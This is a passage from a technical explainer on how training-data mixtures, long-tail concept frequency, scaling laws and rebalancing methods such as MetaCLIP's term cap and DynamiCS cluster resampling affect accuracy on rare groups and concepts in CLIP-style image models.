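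Raising worst-group accuracy can lower *precision*, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. Suppose a test has 100 waterbirds and 900 landbirds. One model correctly labels 60 of the waterbirds and mislabels nine landbirds as waterbirds. A second model correctly labels 90 of the waterbirds but mislabels 90 landbirds. From the first model to the second, accuracy on the worse class rises from 60% to 90%, but precision for "waterbird" falls from 87% to 50%.

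Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in real models. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also had higher average accuracy over equally weighted groups, but usually lower worst-class precision. Which model is better depends on which mistake does more harm, for example missing a disease on an X-ray or sending a healthy patient for further tests.

### Unequal mixtures that work as well as equal ones

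People who can still collect data often don't need the same number of pictures in every group. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 343 different mixtures of four groups for each of four datasets, including versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Many unequal mixtures did about as well as the equal one on a balanced test, and some did better.

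Their mathematical model, which assumes that the features of each group follow a bell-shaped distribution, helps to explain why. Consider a training set in which 40% of the pictures show landbirds on land, 10% landbirds on water, 40% waterbirds on land and 10% waterbirds on water. The groups differ greatly in size, but the background doesn't help identify the bird, because 80% of each kind are on land. With unlimited data, the ideal classifier ignores the background, just as it would if the groups were equal. A real network trained on only a few hundred pictures might still do worse on the birds on water.

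Pan and colleagues also calculated which change in the mixture would raise accuracy fastest, using the current group shares and an estimate of how easily the network separates the classes and the backgrounds. This change often differs from moving towards equal groups, and it improved accuracy faster in three examples. They chose those examples because the theory predicted a large advantage, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

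The method was also tested with resampling. On one version of Waterbirds, repeating pictures from small groups until all groups were equal in size gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, and repeating them to reach the calculated mixture gave 54.1%. The corresponding comparison for discarding pictures from large groups is unusable because the published worst-group accuracy for the equal mixture (83.7%) is higher than the published average over groups (77.7%), which is impossible.

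### Whether the smallest group is the worst

Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, so size alone does not reliably predict which group will have the lowest accuracy. Suppose accuracy with one training picture is 75% for an easy group and 50% for a hard one, and rises by 7 points with each tenfold increase in pictures. The easy group then reaches 89% with 100 pictures, while the hard group reaches only 78% with 10,000.

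Real results show the same thing. Under ordinary training, every group in Waterbirds scored at least 63.7%, including the one with 56 pictures. The worst group in CelebA scored 47.8%, although every group there has at least 1,387 pictures. A change in training can even make small groups do better than large ones in the same dataset, as happened when Sagawa and colleagues set the constant C too high on Waterbirds.

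Groups with no training pictures can be easy to recognise too. Liang and Zou removed pictures of cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees from one training set, and the network still recognised 98.1% and 96.6% of them, respectively. They picked these two subsets because training on them barely affected accuracy on other subsets, which suggested they were easy.

In another experiment, networks were tested on pictures of dogs with shelves after being trained on pictures of dogs in other settings. The training sets were all the same size and contained the same pictures of cats on sofas and beds.

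| Training dogs appeared with | Distance from dogs with shelves | Accuracy on dogs with shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets or beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| Bags or boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| Benches or bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| Boats or surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

None of these training sets included images from the shelf subset, yet accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 24.0%, depending on how similar the training settings were to the test setting. The network that scored 24.0% did much worse than guessing, probably because it had learned to associate indoor scenes with cats. Santurkar and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped more in BREEDS when the test subclasses were less closely related to the training subclasses.

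A group can also lack certain kinds of picture, which can't be seen from its size alone. Jo and colleagues trained networks on a version of CelebA in which the smallest group, blond men, included nobody with glasses, then tested them on blond men with glasses. The worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. The method had given blond men enough weight as a group, but it could not compensate for a kind of picture missing from that group. Jo and colleagues reached 72.1% by also training on slightly altered embeddings of each picture, with larger alterations for smaller groups.

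## How much data robust recognition would need

Image recognisers do worst on the tail, so making them robust mostly means raising accuracy there. The obvious way is to collect more web data. Udandarao and colleagues argue that this is very inefficient, and their argument has three premises:

1. Accuracy on a concept rises by a fixed number of points each time its frequency is multiplied by ten.
2. Concepts have a long tail, so most of them are rare.
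3. New web data contain the concepts in about the same proportions as the old data.

Together these imply that steady gains on the tail take exponentially more data. Suppose a concept's frequency rises from f to kf. By the log-linear relation,

gain = [a + b log10(kf)] − [a + b log10(f)] = b log10(k)

so the required factor is

k = 10^(gain/b)

If new data keep the old proportions, collecting ten times as many examples of a rare concept means making the whole collection ten times larger. If accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase, a gain of 20 points takes 100 times the data. A collection of 400 million pairs would have to grow to 40 billion, and to 4 trillion for another 20 points.

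Because the slope is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimate of how much data is needed. The slopes fitted earlier to four ViT-B-16 models ran from 6.0 to 10.8, so gaining 20 points would take between about 70 and 2,200 times as much data. A measured slope may also be too steep because rare concepts tend to be harder. If the measured slope is 8 and the true one is 4, the same gain would take 100,000 times as much data instead of about 320 times.

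### Log-linear and power-law extrapolation

Many researchers instead describe learning with a *power law*. In Hutter's model, for example, error is proportional to 1/n^β for n training examples. With a β of 0.30, each tenfold increase in data halves the error, which is roughly the slowest typical improvement in Van Horn and Perona's eBird experiments. In the table, both rules start at 40% error. The log-linear rule has a slope of 10 points, and the power law has a β of 0.30.

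| Data | Error, log-linear | Error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 40% | 40% |
| 10× | 30% | 20% |
| 100× | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000× | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000× | 0% | 2.5% |
| 100,000× | −10% | 1.25% |

Reducing error from 40% to 10% takes 1,000 times as much data under the log-linear rule but only 100 times as much under the power law. Below 20% error, the log-linear rule predicts faster improvement, because each tenfold increase in data still removes 10 points, while the power law's halving removes fewer. The log-linear rule eventually predicts a negative error, which is impossible.

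The power law never goes negative, but it does approach zero error, and no model can reach that on a test like ImageNet, with its wrong labels and overlapping classes. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, therefore used a formula with a floor:

error = A × (C + B)^(−α) + E

C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the error that remains however large C becomes, and A, B and α are constants fitted to the results. The formula was fitted to models trained on up to about 3 billion examples, then used to predict that a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion would reach 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet, with a confidence interval of 78.8 to 80.4%. An existing model of that kind had scored 79.2%. A fourfold extrapolation of average accuracy can therefore work well, but this gives little reason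 to trust a thousandfold extrapolation for a rare concept.

The data requirement can be much larger if the error has a floor, meaning a level that more data cannot reduce it below. Suppose each tenfold increase in data halves only the part of the error above a floor of 5%. Reducing the error from 40% to 10% then means shrinking that part from 35 points to 5, which takes about 640 times as much data, compared with 100 times if there were no floor. If the floor is 10%, no amount of data will bring the error down to 10%.

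### Drawing rare concepts under Zipf's law

The second premise, the long tail, determines how large a collection has to be before its rarest concepts have enough pictures. Suppose there are 10,000 concepts with shares proportional to 1/rank, and each picture shows one of them. The sum of 1/rank over all the concepts is about 9.79, so

draws needed for m examples of the concept at rank i = m × 9.79 × i

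| Rank | Share of pictures | Draws for 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 98,000 |
| 10 | 1.02% | 979,000 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 9.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.010% | 98 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0010% | 979 million |

Collecting 10,000 examples of the rarest concept takes about 980 million draws, compared with about a million for the tenth most common concept. After 980 million draws, the collection also has 10 million pictures of the tenth most common concept and 100 million of the most common. A collection with exactly 10,000 pictures of each concept would need only 100 million pictures, about a tenth as many.

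The number of pictures per category can fall faster in the tail than Zipf's law predicts. Van Horn and Perona fitted a curve to the number of pictures per species on eBird and found that it fell slowly among the most photographed birds but in proportion to 1/rank^1.71 in the tail. Within the tail, a species ten times further down the list therefore has about one-fiftieth as many pictures, compared with one-tenth under Zipf's law.

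### The chance of meeting an unseen class

A collection can also lack a class entirely. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on estimating the probability of such unseen classes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their method, the *Good-Turing estimate*, needs only one count:

chance that the next item belongs to an unseen class ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / number of items

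*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes the same quantity as the fraction of a sample's elements that appear exactly once.

The Good-Turing estimate, which is the number of classes seen exactly once divided by the number of draws n, works because a rare class is expected to contribute almost as much to it as to the chance that the next item is new. As in Hutter's model, a class with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^n to that chance. The class appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so its expected contribution to the estimate is p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is almost the same when p is small. The Good-Turing estimate therefore also estimates the expected error of Hutter's memorising learner from its training data alone.

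In a collection of 10,000 pictures drawn from the Zipf example, about 1,840 concepts would appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next picture shows a new concept is therefore 18%.

| Pictures collected | Chance that the next one shows a new concept |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 million | under 0.001% |

A million pictures would include practically every concept at least once, though the rarest would appear in only about ten each. This assumes a fixed list of 10,000 concepts. In open collections such as LVIS, further labelling keeps revealing new categories, so the chance of finding a new one falls more slowly.

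The estimate is quite precise when pictures are drawn independently. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its expected squared error is at most about 0.62/n, so the typical error with 10,000 pictures is no more than 0.8 percentage points. But web pictures are not independent draws. If a site reposts the only photograph of some rare animal, the animal no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate comes out too low.

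Covering combinations of objects and settings takes far more data than covering each separately. Suppose an object appears in one picture in 100,000 and a setting in one in 1,000. If they are independent, they appear together in one picture in 100 million, and collecting 10,000 examples of the pair would take a trillion pictures. With a PMI of −2.3, it would take ten trillion. Uselis and colleagues tabulated which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M and found most of the table empty. Even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occurred rarely or never. These gaps matter because *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* found that CLIP is less accurate on low-PMI combinations.

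A model may not need every combination in its training data. With 100 colours and 100 shapes there are 10,000 combinations, but about 200 of them would be enough if embeddings were exact sums of their parts. CLIP's embeddings are only partly additive, so it probably needs between 200 and 10,000.

### From one billion pairs to one hundred billion

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the largest published test of raw scale. The researchers collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web in many languages, removing harmful pictures and personal information but applying no quality filter. They then took random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs, so all three datasets had about the same proportions of every concept, as the third premise requires.

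The models were all SigLIP models, a variant of CLIP. Each processed 100 billion examples during training, which meant 100 passes through the smallest dataset and one through the largest. The table shows error rates for the biggest network, ViT-H/14.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming objects | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
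| Dollar Street, guessing the location | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Landmarks, naming | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Image-text search, 7 rare languages | 86.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Image-text search, other languages | 53.4% | 43.1% | 41.8% |

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. In the location test, the model gets ten labelled examples of each place and must identify where new photographs come from. Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not significantly change results on the established, mostly Western tests (p = 0.9), but it did on the tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002).

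The cultural gains were mostly in guessing locations rather than recognising objects. The error in naming Dollar Street objects fell by only 1.2 points, and accuracy stayed much lower for poor households than for rich ones. As the training data grew from 1 to 100 billion pairs, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 34.1% in the lowest income group and from 64.5% to 66.1% in the highest.

Wang and colleagues also measured ViT-H/14's accuracy partway through training, which helps separate the effect of new pairs from that of longer training.

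| Test and dataset | 3 billion examples processed | 10 billion | 33 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 billion pairs | 65.5% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, 100 billion pairs | 66.0% | 70.5% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Dollar Street location, 10 billion pairs | 29.4% | 37.2% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Dollar Street location, 100 billion pairs | 35.2% | 42.2% | 44.6% | 46.3% |
| Telugu search, 10 billion pairs | 7.9% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 26.9% |
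| Telugu search, 100 billion pairs | 7.5% | 17.5% | 27.4% | 34.7% |

Training on ten times as many pairs, without repeating any, raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.5% to 75.1%. This gain of 4.6 points is not far below the slope of about 6 points per tenfold increase for the LAION-400M models. Training ten times on the same 10 billion pairs raised accuracy by 4.0 points, so at this scale most of the gain came from longer training rather than new pictures.

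For Telugu, a language on about 0.04% of the web pages, new pairs mattered far more. The two models scored about the same until they had processed 10 billion examples, and drew apart once one began repeating its data. This is the clearest evidence in the study that rare material benefits from more raw data. However, scores did not rise in a very straight line with each tenfold increase in pairs. At the end of training, the model with 1 billion pairs scored 3.6%, the first tenfold increase added 23 points, and the second added 8.

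The Dollar Street location result is weaker evidence than it appears. The model with 100 billion pairs finished 5.4 points ahead, but it was already 5.8 points ahead after 3 billion examples, when neither model had seen any pair twice and both had trained on random samples of the same web data. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance or from some difference between the runs other than the number of pairs.

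### Fresh pictures or repeated ones

*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the value of new pictures depends on how varied they are. The researchers trained networks without labels or captions. Each network learned to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on altered versions of the same picture. They compared training on full collections with training on random subsets, showing the networks the same total number of pictures, counting repeats. To measure accuracy, they labelled each test picture by a vote among the most similar labelled pictures.

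| Collection | Full size | Subset used | Presentations | Change in accuracy from using the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar, satellite pictures | 51.2 million | 1.5% | 200 million | +3.1 points |
| SATLAS, satellite pictures | 11.0 million | 6.25% | 300 million | +1.1 |
| Ego4D, video from head-worn cameras | 38.4 million | 6.25% | 400 million | +1.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | about half | 400 million | −4.6 |

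Losing half of the pictures reduces accuracy more on ImageNet because it covers 1,000 kinds of object, while satellite pictures and video frames often repeat the same scenes. At the largest budget, any subset of YFCC-15M with at least a quarter of the pictures did about as well as the full set. The advantage of a small Maxar subset shrank to 0.8 points when accuracy was measured with a trained classifier instead of the vote.

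These results suggest that more data does not always help, but they are averages over whole tests. A random 1.5% sample of a collection keeps about 15 of every 1,000 pictures of a rare object, and Barseghyan and colleagues did not measure how that affects accuracy on rare objects.

Repeating training data also has limits, at least in language models. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) predicts that when the amount of text is fixed, the best training run goes through it about five times, which is roughly the point where repeated text is worth half as much as new text. Models did worse when the same number of repeats was concentrated on fewer examples. If image models behave similarly, repeating a handful of rare pictures will help much less than finding new ones.

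### Quality filters and rare languages

The third premise, that new data keep the old proportions, depends partly on people, who decide what to keep from the web and how often to show it to a model. Their choices can make rare concepts even rarer. Wang and colleagues trained models on three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each. One was a random sample, one held pairs that a CLIP model rated as good matches, and one held pairs chosen by a classifier they had trained on web data. These are the error rates after 30 billion examples.

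| Test | Random sample | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming objects | 24.3% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| Birds, ten examples per species | 27.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Dollar Street, naming objects | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Dollar Street, guessing the location | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |

Filtering helped with birds but badly damaged the models' ability to tell places apart. A CLIP filter keeps the image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model matches well, so it probably discards some good pairs because that model can't recognize what they show. The other filter, however, slightly improved the naming of objects in Dollar Street.

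Increasing the share of rare languages in the training data worked better than collecting more data. Seven rare languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the data. Wang and colleagues repeated pairs in these languages until each language made up 1% of the training examples. The table shows average search errors for ViT-L/16 models.

| Languages | 10 billion pairs | 10 billion, rebalanced | 100 billion pairs | 100 billion, rebalanced |
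|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rare languages | 77.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Other languages | 46.8% | 47.5% | 45.4% | 45.8% |

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs lowered the error in rare languages by 2.1 points, while rebalancing the 10 billion pairs lowered it by 5.1. Rebalancing raised the error in the other languages by less than one point.

Repeating training examples can help little when there are very few of them, as with Maori. The language appeared on 0.001% of pages, so rebalancing increased its share about a thousandfold. In the larger dataset, the model's success at finding a picture from a Maori caption rose only from 0.4% to 3.8%.

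### What captions omit at any scale

Collecting more captions does not help much if people never write the needed information. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* calls this omission *reporting bias*. Someone who posts a picture of a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because the positions are obvious from the picture and seldom matter. People also seldom count large groups, mention what is absent, or describe what happened before and after.

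The study searched the captions of LAION-2B for words such as "left of", "before" and "not", then checked samples by hand to estimate how many captions used them to describe the picture. The last two columns show the accuracy of ViT-H/14, a large CLIP model, on multiple-choice tests of each skill, and the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Kind of information | Share of captions | CLIP's accuracy | Guessing |
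|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Number | 1.7% | 60.0% | 11.1% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 59.0% | 50.0% |

The study compared 32 CLIP models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs. Scale did not improve how the models handled position or time, barely improved how they handled absence, and improved counting slowly. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help, so English speakers are not the only ones who leave these details out of captions.

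Rarity alone can't explain this, because 0.1% of 2 billion captions is still about 2 million, far more than most animal species have. The study suggests that contrastive training also contributes by letting a model ignore such words. To match "a cat left of a dog" with its picture, the model usually needs only to find the cat and the dog, because few other pictures in the batch show both. The number of captions that contain a word is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learns from it if the rest of the caption already identifies the picture.

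The study proposes asking annotators for the missing information. When people captioned 100 photographs under the standard COCO instructions, 2% of their captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned something before or after the moment shown. When the instructions asked for these things, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. Building a full training set this way was too expensive for the study. In a small test of counting, fine-tuning a multimodal assistant on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, raised accuracy from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it only to 50.7%.

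### Ways around the exponential requirement

Targeted collection requires far fewer new pairs than enlarging the whole dataset. If accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in pairs, a concept that has 100 pairs needs 9,900 more to gain 20 points. Getting them by enlarging LAION-400M a hundredfold means adding 39.6 billion pairs, nearly all of them showing something else. Collecting 9,900 pairs for each of 2,700 rare concepts, about two-thirds of the number of concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted, would take about 27 million. The number of pairs needed per concept still grows exponentially with accuracy, but the rest of the dataset doesn't have to grow.

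Targeting particular concepts works only if pictures of them exist and someone can find them. Even eBird did not have 1,000 photographs for each of 1,000 species, and to photograph a rare event on the road, someone has to keep driving until it happens. Better selection of ordinary web data can also help without such targeting. Nezhurina and colleagues compared three collections of 1.4 billion image-text pairs. ImageNet accuracy improved faster with training on DataComp than on LAION, and it was higher still with DFN, which is more heavily filtered.

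The formula may overstate how much extra data is needed, because learning transfers between concepts. The log-linear line compares concepts within one dataset, where the rest of the data is the same for all of them. When a whole collection grows, the model gets more pictures of a rare concept but also learns from more pictures of everything else. On the line fitted to CC-12M, a concept with 30 pairs has an accuracy of about 34%. LAION-400M is about 33 times as large, so a concept that kept its share would have about 1,000 pairs there, and accuracy at that frequency is about 66%. The gain is 32 points, twice the 16 that the CC-12M slope predicts. This comparison is rough because the two collections differ in make-up and the two models differ in training, but accuracy on ImageNet's tail also rose more than the slope predicted between LAION-400M and LAION-2B.

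Larger models can also substitute for data. If accuracy rises about 6 points with each tenfold increase in frequency, frequency would have to rise a hundredfold to match ViT-L-14's 12-point advantage over the smaller ViT-B-32. Larger models may also make better use of new data. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) summarises earlier work on image models in which small networks soon stopped improving as data grew, while large ones kept improving. The results for rare languages in the 100-billion study fit this pattern. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs lowered the average search error by 1.1 points for the smallest of the three networks, 2.1 for the middle one and 2.8 for the largest.

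## Raising the share of rare concepts without collecting everything

Larger collections and larger models improve accuracy on rare concepts, but both are expensive. It is cheaper to make rare concepts more frequent in training without enlarging everything else. "More frequent" can mean four things.

| What increases | What it can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct pictures of the concept | New views, varieties and settings | Pictures that nobody has taken or posted |
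| Repetitions of the same pictures | More training steps on them | New views |
| Their weight in the training penalty | A larger effect at each step | New views |
| Pictures retrieved for a known task | Better boundaries between the task's classes | Pictures missing from the collection |

Repeating an image ten times in the training data has much the same effect as multiplying its loss by ten. But in contrastive training, a repeated image-caption pair also appears in more batches, so the model is trained to distinguish it from more of the other pairs.

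A good method should raise accuracy on rare concepts in real photographs without lowering it elsewhere. Weighting can reduce accuracy elsewhere. On Waterbirds, reweighting the groups raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points but lowered average accuracy by about 2 points.

### MetaCLIP's cap on common terms

OpenAI described only in outline how it balanced CLIP's data, so researchers at Meta turned the outline into a full procedure, MetaCLIP. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe it as follows:

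1. Compile about 500,000 terms from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of word meanings.
2. Find every term that occurs in each caption, and count the captions that contain each term.
3. If a term has n matches, give it a keeping probability of 20,000/n, or 1 if n is below 20,000.
4. Make a random draw for each term in a caption, and keep the pair if any of the draws succeeds.

If "dog" has 10 million matches and "tailed frog" has 40, the procedure keeps 0.2% of the dog matches and all 40 frog matches. The ratio between them falls from 250,000 to 1 to about 500 to 1. The count for "dog" can still exceed the cap, because a caption that mentions both animals is always kept.

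Capping the number of pairs per term reduced the dataset from about 1.6 billion pairs to 400 million (Meta, 2025). The dataset still had a long tail because a cap adds no pictures of rare things. Parashar and colleagues put the average at about 1,200 pairs per term, but more than half of the terms had fewer than 50, so the rarer half supplied at most about 2% of all matches.

Removing common pictures seems to help. Among ViT-B/16 models trained on 12.8 billion examples, MetaCLIP scored 46.5% on "Let It Wag!", the test of 290 rare concepts, while a model trained on LAION-400M scored 39.1%. MetaCLIP also scored 3.7 points higher on ImageNet. However, OpenAI's model, whose data had the same cap, scored 37.9% on "Let It Wag!", so other differences between the collections must matter too.

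A more controlled comparison is less favourable to the cap. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh and colleagues applied a similar cap to their 128 million labelled pairs, based on concepts detected in the pictures instead of terms in the captions. They compared it with random sampling and with their own method, which balances each batch. The three CLIP models, one for each method, each processed 128 million examples.

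| Sampling | "Let It Wag!" | ImageNet | Average of classification tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.1% | 17.3% | 28.2% |
| Cap on each concept | 5.3% | 18.2% | 26.9% |
| Balanced batches | 7.5% | 21.9% | 30.7% |

The cap lowered average accuracy and hardly changed accuracy on rare concepts. With SigLIP models, it raised the average by 1.6 points, but the gain on rare concepts was again tiny. These were short training runs with low scores, so the cap might do better at full scale.

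To build a balanced batch, the method draws 20,480 random pairs and selects 4,096 of them one at a time. Each candidate's score is the average, over the concepts in its picture, of

(t − n)/t + 1/F

where t is the target number of appearances in the batch, n is the number so far, and F is the concept's count among the 20,480 pairs. With a target of ten, a concept that has two candidates and no appearances yet scores 1.5. One that has 400 candidates and eight appearances scores about 0.2. The method therefore selects the rare concept first, and it stops selecting pictures of any concept that has reached its target.

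### More distinct pictures from other languages and targeted searches

MetaCLIP discarded images with non-English captions, including many pictures of things that English speakers seldom photograph or name. Chuang and colleagues extended the procedure to more than 300 languages, each with its own list of terms and cap.

A single cap would not work because some languages have far more captions than others. For English, Meta had raised the cap to 170,000 to get a collection of 2.5 billion pairs. In a language with a hundredth as many captions, a term with 100,000 matches is very common, yet a cap of 170,000 would keep all of its pairs. Chuang and colleagues therefore set each language's cap so that the terms below it supplied the same share of matches as in English, about 6%. In a test with a small model, ImageNet accuracy was 61.1% with one cap for all languages and 64.7% with separate caps.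 A model trained only on English scored 67.5%.

The table shows results for a larger network, ViT-H/14.

| Training data | Pairs processed | Landmarks | Dollar Street | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 52.8% | 37.2% | 80.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 65.8% | 37.2% | 79.5% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 69.0% | 37.9% | 81.3% |

With the same amount of training, the worldwide data raised accuracy on landmarks by 13 points and lowered it on ImageNet by 0.9. Training for longer, so that the model processed as many English pairs as before, removed the drop on ImageNet. Even with longer training, the smaller ViT-L/14 finished 0.7 points below its English-only counterpart on ImageNet. New pictures can therefore improve recognition of rare things without lowering accuracy on ImageNet, but only if the model is large enough and trains for long enough.

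Targeted searches can cover rare concepts with far fewer pictures. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes EntityNet, a set of 33 million pictures collected using databases of things and how they are related. A ViT-B/32 model trained on EntityNet was 26.1% accurate on a test of 10,000 species, compared with 12.6% for the same network trained on 1.4 billion DataComp pictures. The EntityNet model was less accurate on ImageNet, at 61.5% against 69.2%, mostly because of classes other than living things. It was also trained with less than a twentieth of the computation, so its lower ImageNet accuracy may not be due to the choice of pictures.

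Other recent projects have adapted the cap to data with poor or unusual captions. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) matches pictures to concepts by comparing embeddings instead of relying on captions, then favours pictures with rare concepts. *MicroCLIP* (2026) keeps at most 5,000 microscope pictures of each combination of cell line and cell structure, and adds rotated and mirrored copies for rare combinations. These copies show the same cells, so they are closer to repetitions than to new pictures.

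### DynamiCS, which resamples clusters in every pass

The sampling method that Liang and colleagues tested on DataComp and LAION-400M in 2026 is called DynamiCS. It cuts back common material and repeats rare material, and needs no list of concepts:

1. Compute an embedding of every picture with DINOv2.
2. Group the embeddings into 50,000 clusters, then merge clusters whose centres have a cosine similarity above 0.7. On DataComp, this left about 10,800.
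3. Calculate how many pictures to draw from each cluster.
4. Draw that number at random from each cluster, with repeats if the cluster has too few.
5. Train on the selection, then make a new draw for the next pass.

The number drawn from cluster i is

S(i) = T × c(i)^α / [c(1)^α + c(2)^α + …]

where c(i) is the cluster's size and T is the total for one pass, which Liang and colleagues set to half of the dataset. If α is 1, every cluster keeps its natural share, and if α is 0, every cluster gets the same number. They used 0.2, which turns a thousandfold difference in size into a fourfold one. Here is the effect on an invented collection of 132 million pictures.

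| Clusters | Pictures in each | Drawn from each per pass | Share of collection | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 22,500 | 76% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 9,300 | 18% | 28% |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 5,600 | 6% | 68% |

In each pass, the model processes each picture in a small cluster five or six times on average, but only about 2% of the pictures in a large one. Because the pictures are drawn again for each pass, the model has processed about a fifth of each large cluster after ten passes, rather than the 2% it would have processed with a single fixed draw.

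The exact value of α matters little. In short runs, values from 0 to 0.4 gave between 19.5% and 20.2% on "Let It Wag!", compared with 13.4% for random sampling. Liang and colleagues argue that some imbalance is better than none, but an α of 0.2 beat equal shares by only 0.7 points, and they chose 0.2 using the same tests on which they report their main results.

The next table compares longer runs on 130 million filtered DataComp pictures and separates the effect of resampling clusters from the effect of making new draws.

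| Training pictures | "Let It Wag!" | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random half, fixed | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Random half, new draw each pass | 36.2% | 66.2% |
| Resampled clusters, fixed | 43.7% | 68.0% |
| Resampled clusters, new draw each pass | 46.5% | 69.2% |

Resampling the clusters accounts for most of the gain on rare concepts, but replacing repeated pictures with new ones added another 2.8 points. Even a fixed draw includes nearly every picture in the small clusters, so these extra points probably came from new pictures in the larger clusters.

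To find out which classes benefited, Liang and colleagues divided ImageNet's classes into 25 bins of 40 by their frequency in LAION-400M captions. They graph the results but don't give figures for each bin. Training with DynamiCS worked better than training on a random half of the data at every frequency. It also worked better on rare classes than RECLIP, which processed twice as many examples, with a loss on frequent classes that they call negligible.

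Other tests show larger losses. The table compares DynamiCS with the fixed random half of DataComp, after equal amounts of training.

| Test | Random half | DynamiCS |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 50.7% | 65.2% |
| Flowers | 70.6% | 75.9% |
| Aircraft | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| Cars | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.3% | 41.2% |

Accuracy rose on 15 of 22 classification tests and fell on seven. Accuracy on digits was erratic and recovered with more training, but the drop on cars was more persistent, and DynamiCS still scored only 80.8% after four times as much training. One possible reason is that DINOv2 represents different car models similarly, so they end up together in a few large clusters. DynamiCS would then cut pictures of a rare car model as heavily as those of a common one, because a cluster's size reflects how common a general appearance is rather than how common each concept within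 it is.

DynamiCS adds little computation. Training took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 90 for the random half. Preparing the clusters took another 24, but later runs on the same data can skip that step. Liang and colleagues also report that DynamiCS matched a standard CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, scoring 67.5% on ImageNet against 67.1%, with about 3% of the training compute. Most of that saving comes from using fewer and smaller pictures. RECLIP, which also uses small pictures but samples them at random, took slightly less time than DynamiCS and scored 62.9%.

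Some of the benefit may also come from dropping near-identical pictures rather than from changing the balance. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a method that selects 1% of an archive of satellite pictures. The selection had roughly the same mix of climates, soils and land cover as the archive, yet networks trained on it outperformed those trained on the whole archive in all but one comparison. The study concludes that the gains came mainly from choosing better pictures within each class.

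### How far repetition can go

Rare concepts have few pictures, so any method that raises their share without finding new pictures has to repeat the existing ones. In the invented collection above, ten passes of DynamiCS would use each picture from a small cluster more than 50 times.

The balanced batches of Ghosh and colleagues lost some of their advantage over random sampling as training pairs were repeated. The method skips four-fifths of the candidate pairs, so it reuses the rest more often. In a run of 1.28 billion examples, it repeated some pairs up to 50 times, while random sampling repeated each pair ten times. Before random sampling began repeating pairs, it needed 3.2 times as many training steps as balanced batches to reach the same ImageNet accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that 50 repeats were too many for a pool this small, and note that OpenAI repeated its 400 million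 pairs only 32 times.

Balanced batches worked better when they repeated pairs less often. On a filtered set of 38 million pairs, they repeated each pair at most about seven times, and they raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 10.7% to 12.7% and average accuracy by 2.1 points.

### REAL-Linear, which retrieves pictures for a known task

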